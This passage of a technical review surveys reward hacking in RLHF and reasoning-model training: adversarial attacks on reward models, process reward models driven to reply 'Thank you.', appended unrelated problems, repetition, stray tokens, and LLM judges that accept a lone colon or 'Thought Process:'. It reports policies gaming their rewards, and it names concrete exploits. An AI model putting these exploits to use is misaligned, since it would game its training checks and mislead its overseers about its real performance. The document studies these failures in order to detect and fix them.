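| Response | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10·R₂ | Full formula |
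|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that R₁ likes more than R₂ does | 5 | 1 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| Bad answer that fools R₁ | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Bad answer that fools neither | −3 | −4 | 1 | 37 | −28 |

With equal weights, the policy would get the highest reward by writing good answers that both models score well, but one higher than the other. A large λ removes that incentive, but then the policy can get an even higher reward by writing text that both models score poorly. The threshold rules this out. Below it, the reward still rises with R₁, which leads the policy back towards responses that the target scores highly.

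Bukharin and colleagues tested these parts in a synthetic set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for people. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average and the stand-in scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded in 92.9% of cases. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights, to 0% without the threshold, and to 73.3% without the final filter, which discards responses on which the two models disagree only a little.

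Older attacks on text classifiers did much worse. One replaced words with synonyms and another rewrote answers in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, and neither ever passed this test. Such edits change the wording but seldom turn a good answer into a bad one.

### Failures in three leading reward models

The researchers then attacked three models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators compared about 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method produced them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the response the reward model ranked lower. The last column is for a policy the researchers trained for too long.

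| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-trained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The language-model judges mostly agreed with people, except that Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron. Bukharin and colleagues warn that such judges can overrate the same responses as the reward model. That seems plausible here, because the judge and the reward model both come from the Llama family. The scoring rule may also have lowered the figure, since a language-model judge had to choose the same response regardless of which was shown first.

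Each reward model had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron gave them to answers without punctuation.

The Llama-Nemotron case is relevant to half-degenerate text, which a policy would have to pass through on its way from good answers to full gibberish. But the search does not show that the gibberish raised the score. With λ around 10, the policy gains ten times as much from lowering R₂ by one point as from raising R₁ by one point. It would therefore insert gibberish that left the target's score unchanged or slightly lower, as long as the total stayed above the threshold. Ordinary training gives a policy no reason to add text that does not raise the reward model's score.

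Repeating the prompt is a more worrying failure because the response contains only copied text, so the high score cannot come from a good answer around it. Like repeating a word, it also incurs a fairly small KL penalty, because copied text is easy to predict once the copying has started.

The attacks transferred only weakly between Skywork and the other models, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. This is partly because the attacks on the other two models used Llama-Nemotron as the second model, so the search selected responses that Llama-Nemotron scored low. The result is weak evidence about whether failures found without this selection would transfer.

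### What training for too long produced

The over-trained policy is better evidence about ordinary RLHF, because nobody rewarded it for fooling a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues trained it for 150 steps in the synthetic set-up and 240 with real data, three times the number that gave the best results in each case.

In the synthetic set-up, it fooled the reward model in 8.3% of cases on training prompts and 7.6% on new ones, counting any pair that the reward model and the stand-in for people ranked in opposite orders. Under the stricter test used above, the rates were 2.9% and 1.3%. The responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting, and many were no worse than the starting model's.

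The human judges' rates of 18% to 24% for the three leading reward models are higher, but they are also based on the looser test. Reward models often disagree with annotators about ordinary answers. Even the most accurate one that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, which they used only for evaluation, matched people's choices 79.5% of the time on summaries and 71.5% on the helpfulness data. A disagreement rate of one in five therefore does not necessarily mean that the policy had found an exploit.

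Training past the best point therefore produced mostly readable quirks in these runs, while a policy rewarded for finding failures found them nearly every time. However, the runs lasted only 150 or 240 steps and could miss failures that take longer to develop. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained on scrambled text improved only slowly for its first 500 steps.

### Retraining on the failures

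The loss from the first section explains why rejected examples help. In the toy reward model, r = 4h + 0.3g, the weight on the rare token never changed because no comparison contained that token. Suppose that training now includes one pair in which a good answer (h = 1, g = 0) beats a string of 40 rare tokens (h = 0, g = 40). Their scores are 4 and 12, so the gradient for the weight on g is

−σ(8) · (0 − 40) ≈ 40

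Training lowers the weight, and once it is below 0.1, the good answer scores higher. Another rare token that isn't in the new pair would keep its old weight. A real network shares weights between tokens, so the correction may spread to other tokens, but the loss does not guarantee this.

Bukharin and colleagues build each new training pair from an ordinary response, marked as preferred, and an adversarial response, marked as rejected. The ordinary response must score above average for its prompt, so that the pair does not teach the reward model to favour a poor answer. No person checks the labels, so the method relies on the search for adversarial responses succeeding often enough that few labels are wrong.

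They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it again and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They did this with 8-billion-parameter reward models they had trained themselves, not with the three leading models.

Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as under conventional RLHF. In the synthetic set-up, peak performance hardly rose, so most of the benefit was that performance declined later. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench changed little, from 83.3% to 84.0%. In the real-data runs, the policies were judged by two language models and Llama-Nemotron, which the same search had fooled, so a human evaluation would have been stronger evidence.

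Adv-RM took 672 hours of computing on A100 chips, compared with 224 for conventional RLHF, because each of its two rounds takes about as much computing as a full RLHF run. Performance peaked at around 1,000 adversarial examples and then fell as more were added, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. A policy that has found one exploit tends to repeat it, and thousands of near-copies may teach the reward model too much about that one exploit.

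### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Reusing existing responses is an easier way to widen the training data. *RRM* (2024) adds comparisons between a response written for the prompt and a response taken from another prompt. These are meant to separate qualities that depend on the prompt from features that don't, such as length or formatting. A well-formatted answer to the wrong question becomes a rejected example, so the reward model can no longer rely on formatting alone.

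Bukharin and colleagues found RRM competitive with Adv-RM, although training stayed stable for longer with Adv-RM. They also tried RRM's borrowed responses as attacks on the reward model, and none succeeded. RRM therefore mostly adds examples that the reward model already scores correctly, whereas every Adv-RM example is meant to correct a mistake. Similarly, BLEURT still overrated the hotel review even though its training data included random mismatched pairs. RRM and Adv-RM address different gaps, so a developer could use both.

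### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

An alternative to retraining is to penalise disagreement between reward models while the policy trains. A common version scores each response with several reward models and uses the mean minus the standard deviation. Bukharin and colleagues found that training with either this score or the plain mean was less stable on real data than training with Adv-RM.

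Their synthetic set-up suggests a reason. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses, where disagreement was almost useless for identifying worse answers, and −0.70 on adversarial ones. A penalty on disagreement therefore adds noise to the scores of ordinary answers and becomes useful only once the policy writes strange ones. The experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues are consistent with this, since subtracting the standard deviation usually did no better than taking the mean alone.

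How well an ensemble works also depends on how different its members are. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among summaries, the chosen summaries beat the untuned policy's output on 85.3% of prompts with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretrained model, and 90% with five that were pretrained separately. The two reward models in Adv-RM's synthetic search differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared many errors that the search could not find. When Adv-RM searched for errors in the three leading models, it used a separate system as the second reward model.

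Errors shared across an ensemble of reward models can push a policy towards near-empty text. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained summarisers for factual consistency, and every member of the ensemble gave higher scores to shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Since the members shared this bias, neither averaging their scores nor penalising differences between them could stop the policy from shortening its summaries.

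### Errors that every scorer shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all the reward models cannot be detected from their scores alone. Suppose two reward models both give a response a score of 3. The response may deserve a 3, or it may deserve −1 and both models may have overrated it by 4 points. In either case the scores are the same and the models show no disagreement. Only outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer, can distinguish the two cases.

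They also calculate how much averaging helps. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Four models cut the variance to a quarter if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but only to 62.5% if ρ = 0.5, and in that case adding more models could never bring it below half. When Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to fewer than two. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that model counts as an error shared by the whole panel.

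*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that when a language model is trained on the average of n unbiased reward models, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share the same flawed preferences, adding more of them never closes the gap.

Adv-RM's search can therefore miss the most serious failures, those that fool both reward models, because the policy gets little or no reward for finding them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) avoids the need for a second model by starting from comparisons that people have already labelled. It generates variants of the preferred and rejected responses, gives each variant the label of its original, and keeps those that the reward model ranks incorrectly within the pair. However, this search stays close to responses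 already in the data, where gibberish is least likely to be.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a network, the auditor, to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal state while a policy attacks the fixed reward model. In the auditor's training, a response counts as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but differs from it in a direction unlike the usual differences between preferred and rejected responses. The method does not depend on disagreement between reward models, since two models that agree on a score could still differ in this respect.

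### New exploits after retraining

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether the benefits of retraining last. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model built on psychologists' judgements. Over 200 steps the reward kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

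The researchers collected the habits that the policy had exploited and built about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a high-scoring reply free of those habits with a reply that showed at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against the retrained model, its benchmark score still rose and then fell while its reward increased, and most of its exploits were new.

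This looks less favourable than the results of Bukharin and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things. Bukharin and colleagues found that the decline came later, which is compatible with Baldo and colleagues' finding that it still happened. Baldo and colleagues also retrained only once, and they used far more new pairs than the roughly 1,000 that worked best for Adv-RM, enough to make up a third of their data.

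Baldo and colleagues instead correct the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads a sample of responses and describes any bad habits that the reward model seems to score highly. Another model then checks each new response for these habits and subtracts half a point from the reward for each one it finds. With this correction, the counselling score averaged 3.84 late in training, compared with 3.39 without it. The method reacts only to habits that have already appeared, so it suits gradual failures better than sudden ones.

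A second experiment by the same group produced readable text with a failure similar to BLEURT's hotel review. A policy trained to write short stories against a public reward model used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt. This happened without anyone searching for the word, and despite a KL-based restraint during training.

Wang and colleagues describe a broader family of methods that keep updating the reward model alongside the policy. They warn that, without fresh human judgements or a strong adversary, the two models can converge on the same error, which the policy produces and the reward model scores highly.

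### Protection against other attacks

Retraining against one attack may leave a reward model open to another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their repaired reward models against standard attacks. They ran such tests on their own 3-billion-parameter reward models, which they trained with an extra penalty for any damaged response y′ that outscores its original y:

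penalty = w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

Most attacks started from a rejected response and edited it until it outscored the preferred one, with a limit of 512 edits. The sentence attack instead inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if the score rose. The table compares ordinary training with a combination of four defences. Failed attacks count as 512 edits in the average.

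| Attack | Ordinary training | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and repeated, deleted or swapped words | 93.3% (98 edits) | 62.7% (276 edits) |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% (94 edits) | 64.7% (272 edits) |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% (49 edits) | 97.0% (83 edits) |
| An unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The defences slowed attacks more than they prevented them. A language-model judge preferred the policies trained by RLHF on the hardened reward models in about 46% of comparisons and those trained on the ordinary one in 39% to 43%; the rest were ties. The gain was modest but statistically significant.

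The low rate for inserted sentences shows that a random interruption nearly always lowers the score, at least in these small models. It took a deliberate search to find the gibberish interruptions that Llama-Nemotron tolerates.

### Repairs that do not list every failure

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that developers cannot list every way to exploit a reward model, and that it is easier to describe what normal responses look like. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary responses. On unfamiliar responses the prediction is worse, and they subtract the error from the score:

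cautious score = r(x, y) − λ · ‖predicted state − actual state‖²

The experiment used the score to choose the best of up to 512 answers to school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. The penalty might also work well against gibberish, which should be about as unfamiliar as text can be, but the experiment didn't test this because it only selected among a language model's normal attempts. A policy trained against the cautious score could also learn to produce strings whose internal state is easy to predict.

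*HARVE* (2026) changes the reward model without retraining it. If h is the internal state at the last token and w the weights of the final layer, the score is w · h. HARVE uses a small set of good and exploitative responses to find directions in h that go with exploits, then removes those directions from w. If u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular directions of length one, the new weights are

w′ = w − (w · u₁)u₁ − (w · u₂)u₂ − …

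Moving along those directions then no longer affects the score. On eight reward models and a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, this method worked better than fine-tuning. Like Adv-RM, it still depends on kinds of exploit that someone has already found.

### The missing test on gibberish

Neither Bukharin and colleagues nor Tamber and colleagues tested a retrained reward model on long non-linguistic strings like those that outscored GPT-5's answers. The gradient-guided swaps are the closest test, because hundreds of free token swaps can replace most of the original text. They still succeeded 64.7% of the time against the strongest combination of defences. But those attacks started from a readable answer and only had to outscore the preferred response to a prompt, by any margin.

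The method of Zhang and colleagues would be a good test of retraining because each shuffle of the vocabulary starts the search from a different kind of gibberish. A developer could retrain a reward model on strings found with one shuffle, then repeat the attack with a new one. If the second attack failed or took far longer, the reward model would have learned something general about gibberish. If it succeeded as quickly with different tokens, the retraining would have fixed only the model's scores for the strings it was trained on, much as the counselling policy found new habits after the old ones stopped earning reward.

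## Repetition and stray tokens in the training of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, and developers often train them on problems with known answers. A program called the answer checker compares only the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so a solution of 8,000 tokens gets a single number. To give the policy more guidance, some researchers add a process reward model, which scores each step. Several runs with process reward models ended in near-empty replies or endless repetition, although nobody had scrambled the vocabulary or trained the policy to look for failures.

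### How step scores become a reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the training system has to turn those scores into credit for each step. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. When researchers use step scores only to choose among finished solutions, they typically rank each solution by its lowest score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules in training.

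The invented scores below show what each rule rewards. The original solution's four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, and every harmless step scores 0.9.

| Response | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solution | 2.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| Original solution plus six harmless steps | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| One harmless opening line and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, a policy can raise it by adding harmless steps that score above zero. When the reward is the lowest step score, adding steps can't raise it, but removing the worst ones can, so a policy may cut its reply down to one harmless line.

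Cheng and colleagues show a real nine-step solution. The first three steps only plan the work and score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, while four of the six solving steps score below zero. When the rewards are summed, the first planning step receives a credit of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training therefore makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the policy ended up describing how to solve problems without doing the calculations.

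Their own method, PURE, approximates the minimum by giving low scores more weight:

adjusted score of step i = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T), with the sum over all steps j

When T is close to zero, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step, and the adjusted scores add up to the minimum. In the nine-step example, which uses T = 1, every step gets negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most, at −0.32.

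Cheng and colleagues used each rule to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Qwen family. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the approximate minimum and T = 0.1, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint reached 49.3%.

### Replies with nothing to mark wrong

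Using the minimum only delayed the failure. Whenever Cheng and colleagues relied on the process reward model alone, the policy eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. In the run they plot, this happened at step 270, when accuracy fell sharply while the process reward rose.

Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the reward model. It scores each step from the question and the steps so far, so it cannot distinguish a passing "Thank you." from one that is the whole reply. This may not be the full explanation, because "Happy Birthday." deserves little credit even as a passing remark. The reward model was trained on human labels for steps in real attempts at mathematics problems, where such remarks are presumably rare, so their high scores may also result from poor extrapolation.

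The KL penalty gave almost no protection because its coefficient was only 0.001. If the reference policy replied "Thank you." to a mathematics problem once in a billion times, a policy that always gave this reply would have a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. The penalty would reduce its reward by about 0.02 points.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with a public reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The only reward was the lowest score the reward model gave to any step of a solution, because this model is meant to locate the first wrong step. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had settled on one reply for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

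Training could easily reach this reply because chat models often open a solution with a sentence like it, and the policy only had to stop after its first line. The reply contained no rare token or long string, so it would probably receive only a modest KL penalty. Some language-model judges also accept stock openers like it.

Tiwari and colleagues had also tested the reward model on existing solutions, and the results help explain the collapse. Changing the numbers in a question, so that the solution no longer matched, lowered the reward by 0.85 on average. Removing the question lowered it by only 0.07. The reward model was good at detecting contradictions, but its high scores hardly depended on having a question. A sentence that makes no mathematical claim could therefore score well on any problem, because it contradicts nothing.

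Tiwari and colleagues had missed this weakness in a deliberate search for attacks. They used gradients to look for 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions when inserted between the question and the solution. For the Qwen reward model, the highest reward they found was 0.437, lower than the 0.658 that the solutions scored with nothing inserted. They concluded that the minimum rule protects against such attacks. But their search kept the wrong steps in place, and a policy in training can learn to leave them out. A failed search for adversarial strings is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

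The same training with a second reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, produced long, elaborate solutions instead. This model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score at the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

Rewording the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition, without changing the mathematics, lowered their average reward from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so wording accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The other 57% remained after rewording but does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy had hardly improved.

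Training on AIME problems probably made both failures more likely. A policy this small almost never solves one, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. Cheng and colleagues started with a more capable policy and easier problems, and their policy improved for a long time before it failed.

### Appended problems and extra steps

An empty reply should be less likely to earn a high score from a reward model that evaluates the whole response before giving a verdict. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained 14-billion-parameter language models to judge each step in words and then state whether the answer was correct. The policy's reward was 1 for a "Yes" and 0 for a "No". A response also had to follow three format rules: one marked answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer.

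Without the format rules, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell almost to zero. The policy had learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an easy, unrelated problem with a correct solution. The correct answer to one problem, about how many minutes a walk takes, was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the reward model gave it full marks. A simpler version of the reward model, which gave only the final verdict, worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly.

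The appended problems are readable and correct rather than gibberish. Like BLEURT's hotel review, they were ordinary text in the wrong place that earned high scores for any input. The remedy was simple, because a program can check the format rules without understanding the solution. With the rules in place, the policy trained on the best version of the reward model averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy trained with an answer checker.

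Rahman and colleagues also tried adding step scores to the reward:

reward = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict

The first term is an average over steps, so a policy can raise it by adding correct steps. If 2 steps are wrong, the term is worth 0.358 in a 19-step solution and 0.379 in a 39-step one. The policy started splitting its work into smaller steps during training. It solved one problem in 19 steps early on and in 39 steps later, with simple conversions spread over several lines.

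Other ways of assigning credit had the opposite effect. Rahman and colleagues tested a rule that divides each step's reward by the number of steps, so a correct step earns 1 in a one-step solution but 0.1 in a ten-step solution. The policy then put its entire solution into a single step. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted the group's average step reward once for every step. Their system treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines.

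### Repetition that the answer checker accepted

Adding an answer checker for only a tenth of the problems prevented the "Thank you." replies in Cheng and colleagues' main experiments and raised the best average accuracy to 53.3%. A run with a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still collapsed, but in a different way. This run used both the answer checker and the approximate minimum but doubled the process rewards.

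Until step 360, the run's long and repetitive responses were all wrong, and they did no visible harm. At step 361, the answer checker began to mark some of them correct. By step 365, after only five steps of 512 responses each (2,560 in total), reward and accuracy had collapsed. Response length and repetition kept rising until about step 380.

Training makes every token of a repetitive response less likely if the checker marks the answer wrong, and more likely if it marks the answer correct. A correct response with several thousand repeated tokens therefore reinforces repetition thousands of times. Language models also tend to continue a repeated pattern once it has started, as in the "Mallorca!" example from translation.

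Cheng and colleagues say the process reward model could in principle have detected the repetition but did not, because its training data contained no such patterns. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not retrain the reward model with repetitive solutions marked as bad. A reward model trained only to judge correctness might also accept repetition for a simpler reason: repeating a correct statement does not make it false.

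The approximate minimum may have added a small incentive to repeat. With T = 0.1, a solution with two steps that score 0.7 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.72. Repeating the better step until there are ten copies raises the total to 0.82, because the copies reduce the weight on the weaker step. An exact minimum would stay at 0.7. Cheng and colleagues do not report whether this contributed to the collapse.

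### Measuring repetition

Cheng and colleagues measured repetition by comparing suffixes, the stretches of text from a given position to the end of the response. If the suffixes that start at tokens 100 and 400 begin with the same 50 tokens, the response contains those 50 tokens twice. They measured the length of the shared beginning for every pair of suffixes, turned these lengths into a score, and counted a response as highly repetitive if it scored above 0.2.

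They then tried giving such responses a reward of 0 even when the answer was correct. This hardly helped, because the policy switched to repeating the same content in different words. An invented example is "the total is large, the sum is big, the amount is huge". Few of these words recur in the same order, so the suffixes have little in common. This failure also leaves some doubt about the cause. The policy may have been evading the measure, or repetition may have been only a symptom of a collapse with another cause.

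A simpler measure counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens:

repetition = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from a supplied passage, using a process reward model that checked whether each sentence agreed with the passage. Without further penalties, a policy could earn step rewards by writing true sentences that added nothing. They penalised responses whose repetition exceeded a threshold, measuring repetition as one minus the fraction of three-word runs that are distinct. For example, "the answer is" written three times in a row contains seven three-word runs, of which three are distinct, so its repetition is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

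Nie and colleagues also penalised repeated meaning, which should make it harder to evade detection with synonyms. For each sentence, a text-embedding model finds the earlier sentence closest in meaning. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 points, and the deduction grows by 0.2 with each further repetition of the same point. The fifth repetition therefore loses 1 point, which cancels the whole reward for a correct sentence.

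A model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average answer score of 62.3 with both penalties, 54.7 without the n-gram penalty and 61.1 without the similarity penalty. Literal repetition was evidently the larger problem in these runs. The experiment does not show whether a policy under stronger pressure would produce rewordings that fall just below the similarity threshold.

Compression can also measure repetition, because repetitive text compresses to a very small size. The company Zyphra used this measure when training a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, which Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*. Their system divides each response into chunks and compresses each chunk using recent text as context. If any chunk shrinks to less than 5% of its original size, the response gets no reward, even if the answer is correct.

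The test works in chunks, so it can catch a short burst of repetition inside a long response. But the compressor can refer back only 1,024 bytes, or about 256 tokens if each token takes four bytes. A policy that repeated a 300-token passage word for word would probably pass the test, and so would one that repeated itself in synonyms. Washbourne and colleagues don't report either behaviour.

### Stray tokens from sampling

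ZAYA1-8B also produced gibberish with a different origin. In the middle of a sensible chain of reasoning, the model would write a single unrelated token, such as a rare Chinese character, an Ethiopic letter or an unused placeholder from the vocabulary, and then continue almost as if the token were not there. In several printed examples, the stray token appeared while the model was counting brackets and underscores in a logic expression.

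These tokens came from sampling, which occasionally draws a very unlikely token by chance. Washbourne and colleagues found that the most likely token at these points was a sensible continuation, often "the". The three most likely tokens together usually had about 70% of the probability, and some of the rest was spread thinly over many others.

Long responses make such accidents common. If very unlikely tokens had a combined probability of one in 100,000 at each step, a response of 20,000 tokens would have an 18% chance of containing at least one. Many of ZAYA1-8B's training responses were about that long or longer.

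Washbourne and colleagues detect stray tokens with a rule from an earlier report on Meta's Code World Model. It flags a token that meets two conditions:

1. Its log probability is at least 2 nats below that of a uniform draw from the vocabulary.
2. Its ID number is high, which serves as a rough sign that the token is rare.

ZAYA1-8B's vocabulary has 262,272 entries, so a uniform draw gives each token a log probability of −12.48. The first condition therefore requires a log probability below −14.48, or a chance of less than about one in 1.9 million. The second condition prevents the rule from flagging a common word in an unlikely place.

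The rule is useful for monitoring, but Washbourne and colleagues consider its fixed threshold somewhat arbitrary. They found the rule too imprecise and insensitive to decide which responses should lose their reward. It also stops flagging a stray token once training raises the token's probability above one in 1.9 million, even though the token is then more common.

Their fix is min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In their most degraded checkpoint, the rule flagged 19.9% of responses without min-p and 0.1% with a fraction of 10⁻⁵. Part of this drop is automatic, because min-p excludes nearly all the tokens that the rule can flag. If the most likely token has a probability of 40%, for example, min-p excludes every token with a probability below one in 250,000, which is well above the rule's threshold. The result does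 not show how much gibberish remained above the rule's threshold.

Min-p also rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. The training software has to use the same rescaled probabilities, or it will compute the update for a slightly different policy. Washbourne and colleagues therefore recommend recording which tokens min-p excluded and excluding the same ones in the update.

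### Rewarded gibberish and ignored gibberish

The answer checker assessed only the final answer, so it did not favour ZAYA1-8B's stray tokens, but it still rewarded complete responses that happened to contain them. Washbourne and colleagues report that this likely made the tokens self-reinforcing.

Their training method shows how this could happen. It gives each response an advantage of

(reward − group mean) / group mean

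If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 3 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If a stray token appears at the same rate in correct and wrong responses, the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel on average. On a hard problem with only one correct response in 16, that response has an advantage of 15, so a stray token in it gets a strong upward push. Later updates may be slow to reverse the increase, because a token this rare may not appear again for a long time.

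A KL penalty would do little to stop this at first. If the reference policy would also write the token once in two million draws, the token incurs no penalty until training makes it more common. ZAYA1-8B's training used no KL penalty in the reward.

Rewarded and ignored gibberish need different remedies. Retraining a reward model would not have removed ZAYA1-8B's stray tokens, and min-p sampling would not have removed "Thank you.", which the policy had made highly probable. The table lists checks developers could use to tell which kind they have.

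| Check | If the reward favours the string | If the reward ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the string and score the response again | The score falls | The score stays the same |
| Compare responses to the same prompt with and without the string | Those with it tend to score higher | There is no consistent difference |
| Follow the string's probability during training | It rises steadily | It usually stays low but can rise by accident |
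| Exclude very unlikely tokens from sampling | The string remains once it is probable | Most stray tokens disappear |

The first check is the most direct because it tests the reward itself. A rising probability is weaker evidence, as the repetition in Cheng and colleagues' run illustrates. The answer checker would presumably have given the same reward without the repeated passages, as long as the answer remained, yet the repetition spread within five steps. Rescoring the responses from steps 361 to 365 with those passages removed would show whether the repetition raised the process reward model's scores or merely didn't lower them.

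## Language-model judges that accept a colon as an answer

An answer checker that follows fixed rules can reject a correct answer because of its notation. For example, it may mark 45° wrong if the answer key has π/4. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three common checkers for mathematics. Nearly every answer they accepted was correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. On questions from physics, finance and other fields, they rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers.

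Many developers therefore prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to compare each response with the reference answer. LLM judges handle differences in notation much better, but some accept a lone colon as the solution to a mathematics problem.

### From a score to a verdict

LLM judges can score a response, rank several or pick the best, as Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe. The judges discussed here mostly just decide whether a response is correct. Such a judge reads the question q, the reference answer a* and the policy's response o:

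J(q, a*, o) → YES or NO

The policy receives a reward of 1 when the judge outputs YES and 0 when it outputs NO. A colon that fools the judge can therefore only tie with a correct solution, so the policy gains from it only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. A scalar reward model normally reads no reference answer, and its score has no fixed ceiling, which is how the gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' paper could outscore GPT-5's answers.

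Inside the network the two designs are more alike. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, studied judges that give their verdict in the first token they write. Before choosing that token, the network computes a number z for every entry in its vocabulary, and a higher z means a higher probability. Apart from a constant, the verdict depends on

F = z(No) − z(Yes) = (w_No − w_Yes) · h

Here h is the network's internal state at the last token it has read, and the w's are the weights for the two words. The judge answers YES when F is negative, so −F has the same form as a scalar reward model's score, except that the policy's reward depends only on whether −F is above zero. Any response that moves h far enough in the direction that lowers F earns the full reward.

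### A training run that ended in two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the reference policy shot up. When they tested the trained policy on about 5,000 new questions, it wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases. Nearly all the other responses were also just opening phrases, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

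Policies trained on process reward models have also ended up repeating similar stock phrases, but those reward models were not given the correct answer to compare responses with. This judge had the correct answer in its prompt and still accepted responses that contained no answer.

### What a colon earns

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty or nearly empty responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were openers, including the word "Solution" in four languages. None answers anything, so every YES from a judge is a false positive. The prompt for the general-purpose judges even included an instruction to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

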